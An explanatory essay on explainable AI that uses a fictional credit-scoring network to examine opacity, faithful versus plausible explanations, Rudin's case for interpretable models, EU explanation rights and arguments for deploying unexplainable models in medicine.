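# Explainable and unexplainable AI, and the filtering problem for explanations of learned classifiers

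## Learned classifiers and what it takes to explain one

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people understandable reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are functions that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label an email "spam" or "not spam", a photograph of a mole "malignant" or "benign", or a loan application "accept" or "refuse". Some classifiers are easy to explain, but others are hard to explain even for the people who built them. Researchers disagree about how much that matters and whether better methods could change it.

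*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) describes a classifier of coloured blocks that is easy to explain. If the block is red, the output is 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box; if the block is blue, the outputs are reversed. This is a decision tree, a set of nested if-else questions that a programmer could have written by hand, and one line is enough to explain fully why a blue box got a 1.

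Nobody knows how to write rules by hand that reliably distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Programmers can instead write a procedure that searches for a suitable function, given enough examples.

### How training sets the weights

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual form of this search, supervised learning. Developers collect training data, which consists of pairs: an instance *x* (a picture, say) and its correct label *y* (the name of the animal). They then pick an architecture for a neural network. A "neuron" in such a network is a small function. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function that works roughly like a threshold:

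output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The network consists of many connected neurons, usually arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The architecture specifies the number of neurons and how they connect, but not their weights. It therefore defines a huge family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training is a search through that family.

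The search needs a measure of error, called the loss function. Suppose a network that scores borrowers outputs 610 for a past customer whom a human assessor scored at 580. The squared loss is 30², or 900. If raising a certain weight a little would push the output to 611, the loss would grow to 961, so the weight should go down instead. Gradient descent, the standard method, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the average loss over many examples, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats. When the average loss is low enough, the developers try the network on a test set of examples that they kept out of training. If it does well, they normally put it to use; otherwise, they change the architecture or the training settings and start again.

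Training a classifier doesn't require anyone to state a rule. The developers choose the data, the architecture and the loss, and the training algorithm computes the weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines well. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Every weight was open to inspection, but they knew of nobody who could say how the network told a cat from a dog.

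### Lucie and SmartCredit

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell a story in *Making AI Intelligible* about Lucie, who applies to her bank for a mortgage. She provides her financial history and access to her social media accounts, and a few minutes later learns that the bank has refused her because her credit score is only 550. A neural network called SmartCredit produced the score, which is always a number between 1 and 1000. Another part of the system turns a low score into a refusal, so the two parts together make a classifier with the classes "accept" and "refuse".

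SmartCredit has 10 layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections between the layers (nine gaps of 128 × 128 connections each, or 147,456). Lucie's file is entered as a list of about 100,000 integers, including her number of Twitter followers and how often she has "liked" commercial posts on Facebook. The 150,000 figure excludes the connections from this list to the first layer, which would add another 12.8 million if every integer is connected to every first-layer neuron. SmartCredit would still be much smaller than a modern language model, which has billions of weights.

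Lucie asks what "550" means, and the bank can easily answer that it rates her creditworthiness as poor. She then asks what makes this number an assessment of creditworthiness at all. To answer that, the bank has to explain how SmartCredit was developed. Its programmers had a database of millions of old cases, each with a person's full history and the score a human assessor had given. Training adjusted the network's weights until its outputs matched the assessors' scores. With different training data, the same program might have ended up predicting people's politics or their favourite films. Cappelen and Dever spend most of their book on whether facts like these can give a number its meaning, which is a question for the philosophy of language. But the training history explains fairly well why SmartCredit produces credit scores rather than film recommendations.

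The training history does not explain why *Lucie* got 550, which is the question that bothers her most. It is the same for every score SmartCredit has produced, so it cannot explain why her score differs from that of an applicant who got 800.

The bank shows Lucie the complete trace, the full record of every computation that led from one input to its output. It starts with her 100,000 integers and follows the numbers from layer to layer to the final output, 550. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, where the first number in the output is 13,483, and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number has no meaning on its own. She then asks whether the reason was her low income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in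 the input, but it cannot tell her how they affected SmartCredit's output except by pointing to the calculation again.

The trace is accurate, and the bank is not holding anything back. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the trace the "straightforward explanation", available for any neural network, and notes that it is in effect a formal proof that this input gives this output. The proof is valid, but it is usually neither concise nor illuminating as an explanation. Working by hand without sleep, at one multiplication a second, Lucie could check the connections between neurons in about 41 hours and the links from the input list in another 148 days. She would have confirmed that the answer is 550 without learning about the French films.

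### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

People who call an algorithm a black box can mean different things. Sometimes the owner will not let anyone look inside. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" and gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Disclosure would solve this. Sometimes the algorithm is open to inspection, but the person looking at it cannot read code and does not know what a weight is. Lessons or a hired expert would help.

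Neither remedy works for Lucie. Her bank has disclosed everything, and its own staff are no better able than she is to say what her income contributed. The obstacle is complexity. The model does too much computation, in too unfamiliar a form, for anyone to follow. Søgaard calls a network "inference-opaque" when human *experts* who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. The word "opaque" is best kept for models whose workings people cannot follow even with full access. Secrecy and lack of skill cause real harm, but they have known remedies and are not at issue here.

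A dispute in Austria shows how easily secrecy and complexity get mixed up. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. A firm that pleads trade secrets must show the material to a court or a supervisory authority, which then weighs the competing interests. Merely handing over an algorithm removes the secrecy but not the complexity, and the judges held that it does not count as an explanation because it is not concise and intelligible enough.

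To find where the complexity comes from, Søgaard takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, adds one property that neural networks have, and checks whether it becomes opaque. Nonlinearity doesn't make it opaque, since the little tree for coloured blocks is already nonlinear. Neither do continuous quantities, since a tree that splits on height and age is still easy to read. Size does make a model opaque, as a classifier that counts positive and negative words in film reviews shows. For a short review, one can say that these eight words outweighed those four. As reviews get longer, the list of relevant words soon grows too long to hold in mind, although each step is as simple as before. This seems right, and it means that avoiding neural networks isn't enough to avoid opacity, since a decision tree with a million nested questions is also opaque.

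(Researchers also ask how the training data produced these particular weights, which Søgaard calls training-opacity and Stein and Raidl call learning opacity. Lucie's complaint is about the finished function, whatever its history.)

### Faithful and comprehensible

Any explanation Lucie could use must leave out nearly all of the trace, and what remains may no longer describe SmartCredit.

What she stands to lose is usually called faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. For example, "We refused you because your income is low" is plausible, but it may have nothing to do with the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a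 program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

An explanation can also help people do better work without showing how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the "important" words in a text. When its answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and their own decisions improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

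Researchers can judge whether an explanation is faithful only indirectly, through proxies that each rest on their own assumptions, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). One appealing proxy, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the bank blames Lucie's late payments and that explanation is faithful, she should be better able to predict how SmartCredit would score someone just like her who had paid on time. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that existing criteria give different answers about which of two explanations is more faithful. A claim that a method is "faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used. Jacovi and Goldberg would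 add that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the computation loses something.

Lucie also needs the explanation to be comprehensible, which means that the person who receives it can understand and use it. The strictest standard in the literature is what Lipton (2016) calls simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model meets it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is vague, but human patience and memory limit how vague it can be. Another standard, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. SmartCredit fails this standard because the number 13,483 has no such meaning.

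The complete trace is as faithful as an explanation can be and almost useless to Lucie. A soothing invention would have the opposite faults.

### What to explain, and when

How hard a classifier is to explain depends on what one wants explained. Lucie wants an explanation of a single decision, while a regulator who suspects that SmartCredit marks down everyone from certain districts wants to understand the whole model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses the standard terms, "local" for the first kind of understanding and "global" for the second. Global understanding can be much harder to reach. A decision tree that is 20 questions deep can have over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to survey, but each decision takes only 20 answers to explain. A statement that holds for the model overall, such as "income usually matters most", may also be false in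 Lucie's case.

A post hoc explanation comes after training, for a model that wasn't built to be understood. The bank would keep SmartCredit and add, for example, a list of the inputs that counted most or a similar past case. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough for people to follow directly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests several, including decision trees of limited depth and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas. If the bank scored Lucie with a short formula, it could show her that formula, and the explanation could not differ from the computation.

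Calling a model "inherently interpretable" does not guarantee that advantage. Lipton argues that linear models and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a large enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that gives different weights to different words of a network's input. Many researchers took those weights to be a built-in explanation of the output, until later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

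Cappelen and Dever believe that Lucie is entitled to understand why the bank refused her, but they concede that their book gives her no procedure for finding out. These positions are consistent, because the bank could owe her an explanation that nobody knows how to give. People who argue about explainable AI sometimes confuse two questions. The first is whether banks, hospitals and courts should have to explain the decisions they make with opaque models, or whether a good enough record of being right will do. The second is whether good explanations are possible at all. That depends on solving the filtering problem, which means deciding what to cut from the complete trace so that Lucie can follow the rest and the rest is still true of SmartCredit.

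## The case for requiring explanations

Other people besides Lucie have reasons to ask how SmartCredit works. The bank's engineers may want to check it for mistakes, and a judge may have to decide who is to blame for one. A regulator may worry about what it will do in the next recession. An answer that satisfies one of these people can be useless to the others, so it matters which argument for explanation someone is making.

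### What people want explanations for

A classifier can do well on its test set for a bad reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers noticed that it was picking up the word "portable" in some of the images, which describes the X-ray machine and not the patient's lungs. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences, so a model that exploits them will pass the test. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem, but a doctor who could see what the model relied on would notice it, so a hospital shouldn't judge the model by its test score alone.

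Engineers can find errors with an imperfect explanation. If it roughly shows that the network depends on one corner of the picture, they can cover up the word there, run the network again and see whether the answer changes. Even Rudin, a critic of post hoc explanations, thinks one would have exposed this mistake.

Lucie's own argument is that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. To do so they have to point to something wrong with the decision, such as a false record or a factor that should not have counted, and they can't do that without knowing what it was based on. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations, applies this reasoning to credit, insurance, jobs and housing. For an appeal, the explanation has to cover one particular decision in terms that Lucie understands,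 and it has to be faithful. If the bank blames her late payments when the French films changed the outcome, she will waste her appeal on the late payments.

Other people want explanations so that they can hold someone responsible. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, point out that we usually have to know why someone acted before we can praise or blame them. We would judge a loan officer who refused Lucie because he misread her payslip differently from one who refused her because he disliked her surname. Rudin adds that a company can profit from a complicated risk score while a prisoner serves extra years because of a mistake in it, and that the company has little reason to be careful if nobody can trace the mistake. Holding someone responsible requires the actual reasons for a decision. It also requires facts that no account of the weights can supply,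 since whether the bank was negligent depends on what its staff knew and which tests they skipped.

The last argument is that explanations make models safer to use when conditions change. A test score is evidence about cases like those in the test set, but eventually a hospital buys new X-ray machines or a wildfire fills the air with smoke. People who know what a model relies on can work out beforehand whether such a change will cause errors, which they can't do from its score alone. During the California wildfires of 2018, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a machine learning model from an outside company. Rudin reports that this model, made by BreezoMeter, rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars.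 She doubts that the public will ever learn why. The case is partly about secrecy, because the model was a trade secret, but even if the weights of an opaque model had been published, nobody could have worked out from them how it would behave in smoke.

This is the hardest of the four demands to meet. The explanation has to support predictions about untried inputs, and a list of the features that mattered in past decisions can't do that. The explanation has to be global and describe both which features the model uses and how it combines them.

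The strength of these arguments depends on the stakes. Few people want a right to appeal a low-stakes decision such as a film recommendation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* points out that machine learning developed on tasks like handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive may be unacceptable.

### DARPA's programme

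People who accept these arguments disagree about what to build. One group keeps the opaque model and explains it after training. This approach became a research field in 2016, when the US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's present shape to that programme. The programme funded post hoc techniques such as LIME, which imitates a model with a simpler one, and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image. Inherently interpretable models received less attention.

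DARPA's main aim was to give users the right amount of trust in AI. Babic and Cohen quote its description of soldiers who will need to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. By that standard, an explanation fails if it makes a soldier trust a bad recommendation.

Explaining a model after it has been trained is attractive because it leaves an accurate model unchanged. DARPA's call for proposals included a chart that plotted learning methods by accuracy and explainability, with the more accurate methods being less explainable. If the chart is right, anyone who wants the best predictions has to start with an opaque model and explain it as well as possible. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and has no units on its axes. She also doubts that a fair experiment could produce such a chart, since that would require comparing, say, a decision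 tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Ten years on, even people who work on explanation dispute the programme's legacy. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave users only shallow explanations. The least used kind of explanation, in which the user and the system interact and adapt, helped people most.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build one model that people can follow instead of an opaque model and a second model to explain it. She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated to understand or secret, so her term covers more than "opaque" does here. She considers a model interpretable if developers have restricted its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. For tabular data, this often means using very few features,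 because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

Her first complaint about post hoc explanations is that they must sometimes be wrong. If a simple model matched the black box everywhere, one could use the simple model instead. So the match is imperfect, and an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. The bank could partly fix this by running both models on Lucie's file and checking that they agree.

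Two models can also agree for different reasons, a worse problem that that check wouldn't help with. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model could not settle the question. She argues that "summary of predictions" would be a more accurate name for such a model than "explanation".

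An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same, but someone who saw only the husky map might well find it convincing.

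COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to do that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and a published formula would show them. Staff also have to type more than 130 pieces of information into COMPAS by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Adding an explanation model does nothing about these errors, and it gives engineers two models to debug.

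Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes too far, as an example in her own appendix shows. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, *or* at least four bad past trades, *or* a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. The full rule might have hundreds of such clauses, too many for anyone to take in. The bank can still show each refused applicant the one clause that applied, and that short explanation is completely faithful. Rudin's argument works against a simple model meant to replace a complicated one everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a short, true explanation of a single decision.

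She also answers several defences of black boxes. Some defenders worry that people will game a published model, but she replies that a good credit score should be hard for people to raise without becoming more creditworthy. Others claim that black boxes find hidden patterns, and she replies that an interpretable model can often find the same ones. She grants that interpretable models take more work and expertise, but thinks the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high. She considers the most serious obstacle to be commercial, since few customers would pay for each use of a formula that fits on a card.

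For that reason she proposes two laws. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The weaker law seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence that the stronger one depends on.

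### Three rules and COMPAS

Both proposals assume that equally accurate interpretable models are often there to be found. Rudin's best-known evidence is a comparison between COMPAS and this list of rules:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
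- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a police officer might have made up over lunch, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from data. CORELS searches for the rule list *f* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to discard large groups of lists that cannot contain the best one. In under a minute, it found the best list for these data and proved that it was the best.

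The data and accuracies come from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), by Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues. They took ProPublica's records of 7,214 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 6,907 records with no missing data. Within two years, 46% of these people faced a new criminal charge. They split the records into ten parts and tested the method on each part after training it on the other nine. The rule lists were right for 66.5% of the test cases on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across the ten tests. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Given that variation, the half-point difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. Rudin adds that the rule lists and COMPAS make similar proportions of each type of error.

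Both methods are also wrong about one person in three. Predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time.

A more important limit of the comparison is that COMPAS isn't a learned model. Experts designed it, and Rudin believes it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. So the result shows that courts could replace an expensive secret score with a free public one without losing accuracy, but not that three rules can match an opaque neural network. Her evidence for that comes from other recidivism studies, in which standard machine learning methods did about as well as interpretable ones.

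### Where simple models keep up

Rudin has a general reason to expect such results. She calls all the models whose accuracy on a dataset comes within a small margin of the best the "Rashomon set". Because datasets are finite, many quite different models may fit the same data almost equally well. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models, which would be both interpretable and accurate.

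She wrote "probably", and the argument is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Re-arrest depends on many things that court files don't record, so no method predicts it well, and a crude rule can easily come close to the best. Good networks are almost always right about photographs of cats and dogs, and almost no simple model one could write down is that accurate. Even where a good simple model exists, finding it may be a very hard computing problem.

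Rudin's claim holds up best on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age, debt or number of late payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by using an interpretable model to find and correct mistakes in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one that Rudin and colleagues had built won a prize. These are mostly her own projects, and specialists in interpretable models may get more out of such models than an ordinary bank would. But credit data are what Lucie's bank should care about, and the FICO result makes it hard to believe that the bank needs a model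 with 150,000 connections that uses her taste in films.

Pixels, sound and free text are different. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a person, so a short list of such rules wouldn't be interpretable even if it worked. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and she offers a different kind of interpretable model for them. Chen, Li and colleagues add a layer to the end of a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, the network adds up how closely the bird's head, throat and other parts match those of a typical sparrow, and does the same for other species. These comparisons are part of the computation, and the networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. However, the network also learns what counts as "similar", and the layers below the new one are still those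 of an ordinary deep network. A birdwatcher can therefore see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it matched them on colour, texture or something no birdwatcher would notice.

Babic and Cohen agree with much of Rudin's criticism of post hoc explanations, which they regard as rationalisations, but they think she is too hopeful about interpretable models. They argue that in some cases, which they expect particularly in medicine, no interpretable model can match the most accurate one. They disagree with Rudin partly because they reserve "interpretable" for simple models like linear regressions and shallow decision trees, which excludes the bird network. If the bird network counts, as Rudin wants, the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy looks smaller, but "interpretable" no longer guarantees that a person can follow every step.

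More recent work offers little support for Rudin's claim outside tabular data. Afroogh and colleagues criticize post hoc explanation at least as strongly as she does, yet in 2026 they describe the most successful pattern-recognition models as relying on opaque internal representations. Nobody has written a rule list that can do what a large language model does. Rudin's claim seems right for recidivism, credit and many other tabular problems, unproven for medical images, and wrong for open-ended language. Where the trade-off is real, Babic and Cohen want legislators to choose openly between accuracy and interpretability, because they think explaining a black box afterwards gives only the appearance of both.

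### What European law requires

European legislators have so far required explanations without requiring interpretable models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A firm may make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human step in, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation's preamble mentions one, and Babic and Cohen list authors on both sides.

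The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the argument on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. The case also shows why faithfulness matters. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford the contract. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to hand over its mathematical formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check the answer.

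The judges held that people in Lucie's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. Neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is acceptable, so the complete trace that Lucie's bank offered her would not have been enough. The judges also held that complexity does not release a firm from the duty to explain, so the bank could not use SmartCredit's complexity as an excuse.

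Rudin had complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be faithful to the model. The phrase "actually applied" strongly suggests that it does, although the judges gave no test for faithfulness. They did suggest that a national court might accept an explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Lucie's bank could do this now by changing her income in the file, running SmartCredit again and reporting the new score. That report would be exactly true of the model.

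Rudin doubts that this is enough for high-stakes decisions. Many different changes may turn a refusal into an acceptance. One applicant might qualify by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week, and the bank doesn't know which is easier for her. Appeals raise another problem, because Lucie could learn that a higher income would have helped and still not know whether the French films hurt her, unless the bank happened to try removing them.

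The EU's AI Act adds a separate right in Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list covers uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, which includes credit scoring. Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one way, because it also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. But it requires less information about the model. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which it might be able to do without saying much about what happens inside the network.

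Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the Act's other rules (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). For systems on the Annex III list, the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the rules that define high-risk systems, and the duties of those who make and use them, to 2 December 2027. It doesn't amend Article 86, which is among the Act's remedies. Until December 2027, a bank could argue that no system is yet legally "high-risk" and that nobody can claim the right, while a customer could reply that Article 86 already applies.

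Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems put into service before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If SmartCredit is running before then and the bank doesn't significantly change its design, Lucie will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

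## The case for using AI that cannot be explained

European law assumes that Lucie's bank can explain its decision if it tries hard enough. Some people who object to requiring explanations claim that they are unnecessary, because an opaque model with a good enough record is safe to use. Others claim that explanations are impossible, at least for the models most worth using. Neither claim implies the other. A hospital might use a diagnostic model that nobody can explain yet and expect someone to explain it in a few years. Or it might decide that nobody will ever be able to explain the model, and refuse to buy it for that reason.

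Most of the published argument is about the first claim, and a lot of it concerns medicine.

### Aspirin, lithium and test scores

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues from cases like these that doctors should judge diagnostic software as they judge drugs, by how well it works. He thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because a less accurate model harms some patients.

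In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a general theory he calls computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs, and that they can know it is reliable without seeing inside it. He compares the algorithm to a microscope, which biologists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, trained people operate it, and other scientists can accept or reject what its users report.

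Durán doesn't think that a high test score makes an algorithm reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to sort people into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by their faces. It scored 0.954, meaning that it would rank a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group 95.4% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still holds that the network's output wouldn't justify calling anyone a criminal, because facial traits alone are no grounds for that belief.

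This seems right, but it also supports the case for explainable AI. If the two sets of photos came from different sources, the network may have learned to tell the sources apart, much as the pneumonia network learned to read the word "portable". The quickest way to find out would be to look at what the network was using.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A drug trial measures how many patients get better, while a classifier's test measures how many scans it labels correctly. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that accurate labelling doesn't guarantee that patients get better, because a diagnosis only helps if a doctor acts on it. The paper cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which people reject a program's advice even after watching it do well. Experts in the field are especially prone to this, and so are people who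 have seen the program make a small mistake or who find it opaque.

A model that detects fewer cancers could still get more patients treated if doctors acted on a larger share of its warnings. Suppose an opaque model detects 95 of every 100 cancers, but doctors act on only 80% of its warnings. Then 76 patients get treatment. If an interpretable model detects only 90 but doctors act on 90% of its warnings, 81 patients get treatment.

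Hatherley and colleagues don't report a trial in which this happened, and they claim only that it may happen in some cases. Doctors could also trust an interpretable model too much. Still, the objection weakens London's case. If software should meet the same standard as aspirin, a hospital needs evidence that patients do better with it, and Hatherley and colleagues say that even the most accurate systems lack such evidence. They accept that the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using opaque models.

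Patients may want more than good trial results. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) grant that opaque software is no worse than an unexplained drug if only medical outcomes matter. But they argue that medicine also involves relations between people, and that an opaque system leaves patients without answers to important questions about their treatment. How much weight this objection deserves probably depends on the question. If a patient asks why the doctor thinks they have cancer, a biopsy result may be a good enough answer, but there is no comparable test result to explain why a patient didn't get a transplant.

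### Whether people do any better

Human decisions are hard to explain too. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) reported on, also think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how judges, recruiters and doctors decide.

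In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes the argument and sets out its two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The second premise looks weaker. If loan officers and SmartCredit are equally opaque, a regulator could reasonably demand more of both. The regulator also has reasons to ask more of the software. A loan officer's odd prejudice affects only the applicants she sees, but the same flaw in SmartCredit would affect every applicant. Human mistakes are also more familiar. A tired radiologist may miss a case of pneumonia, but she won't diagnose one from the label on the X-ray machine, so her hospital doesn't have to guard against that. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also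 defend a double standard in two kinds of situation.

The first premise is also questionable. Doctors can't recount all of their reasoning, but they can usually say something useful about how they reached a diagnosis, and a colleague can question them about it. Several papers reviewed by Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reject the comparison on similar grounds. Zerilli and colleagues are right that such answers are sometimes rationalisations. The argument does work against anyone who demands a *complete* account of a model's reasoning, since no doctor or loan officer could give a complete account of their own.

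### Ross on experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks opaque AI should be compared with specialists, not with ordinary human reasoning. A patient without something like an oncologist's training can't follow an oncologist's reasoning, but can still sensibly take the oncologist's advice. People evacuate their homes on the word of meteorologists whose models they have never seen. Ross concludes that transparency is mostly a stand-in for trustworthiness, and that opaque AI is acceptable where people can establish its trustworthiness another way.

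Her conditions are strict. She adapts them from the philosopher John Hardwig, who asked when a layperson should defer to an expert:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task at the scale intended for the opaque model.
- Transparent models could not, in practice, do the task.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model well enough in the time available.

To decide on a particular use, she would first ask whether the decision could do anyone significant harm or good. If not, the opacity doesn't matter. If so, she would ask whether a transparent process could do the job as fairly, accurately and quickly. If none could, she would ask whether the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not attempting the task.

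SmartCredit would probably fail at the second question. People have assessed mortgages for a long time, and interpretable models did as well as opaque ones in FICO's competition on loan defaults. Ross says that her framework rules out many of the notorious systems already in use. She is thinking of tasks like predicting extreme weather or protecting the world's food supply, where refusing to use the best model could also cost lives.

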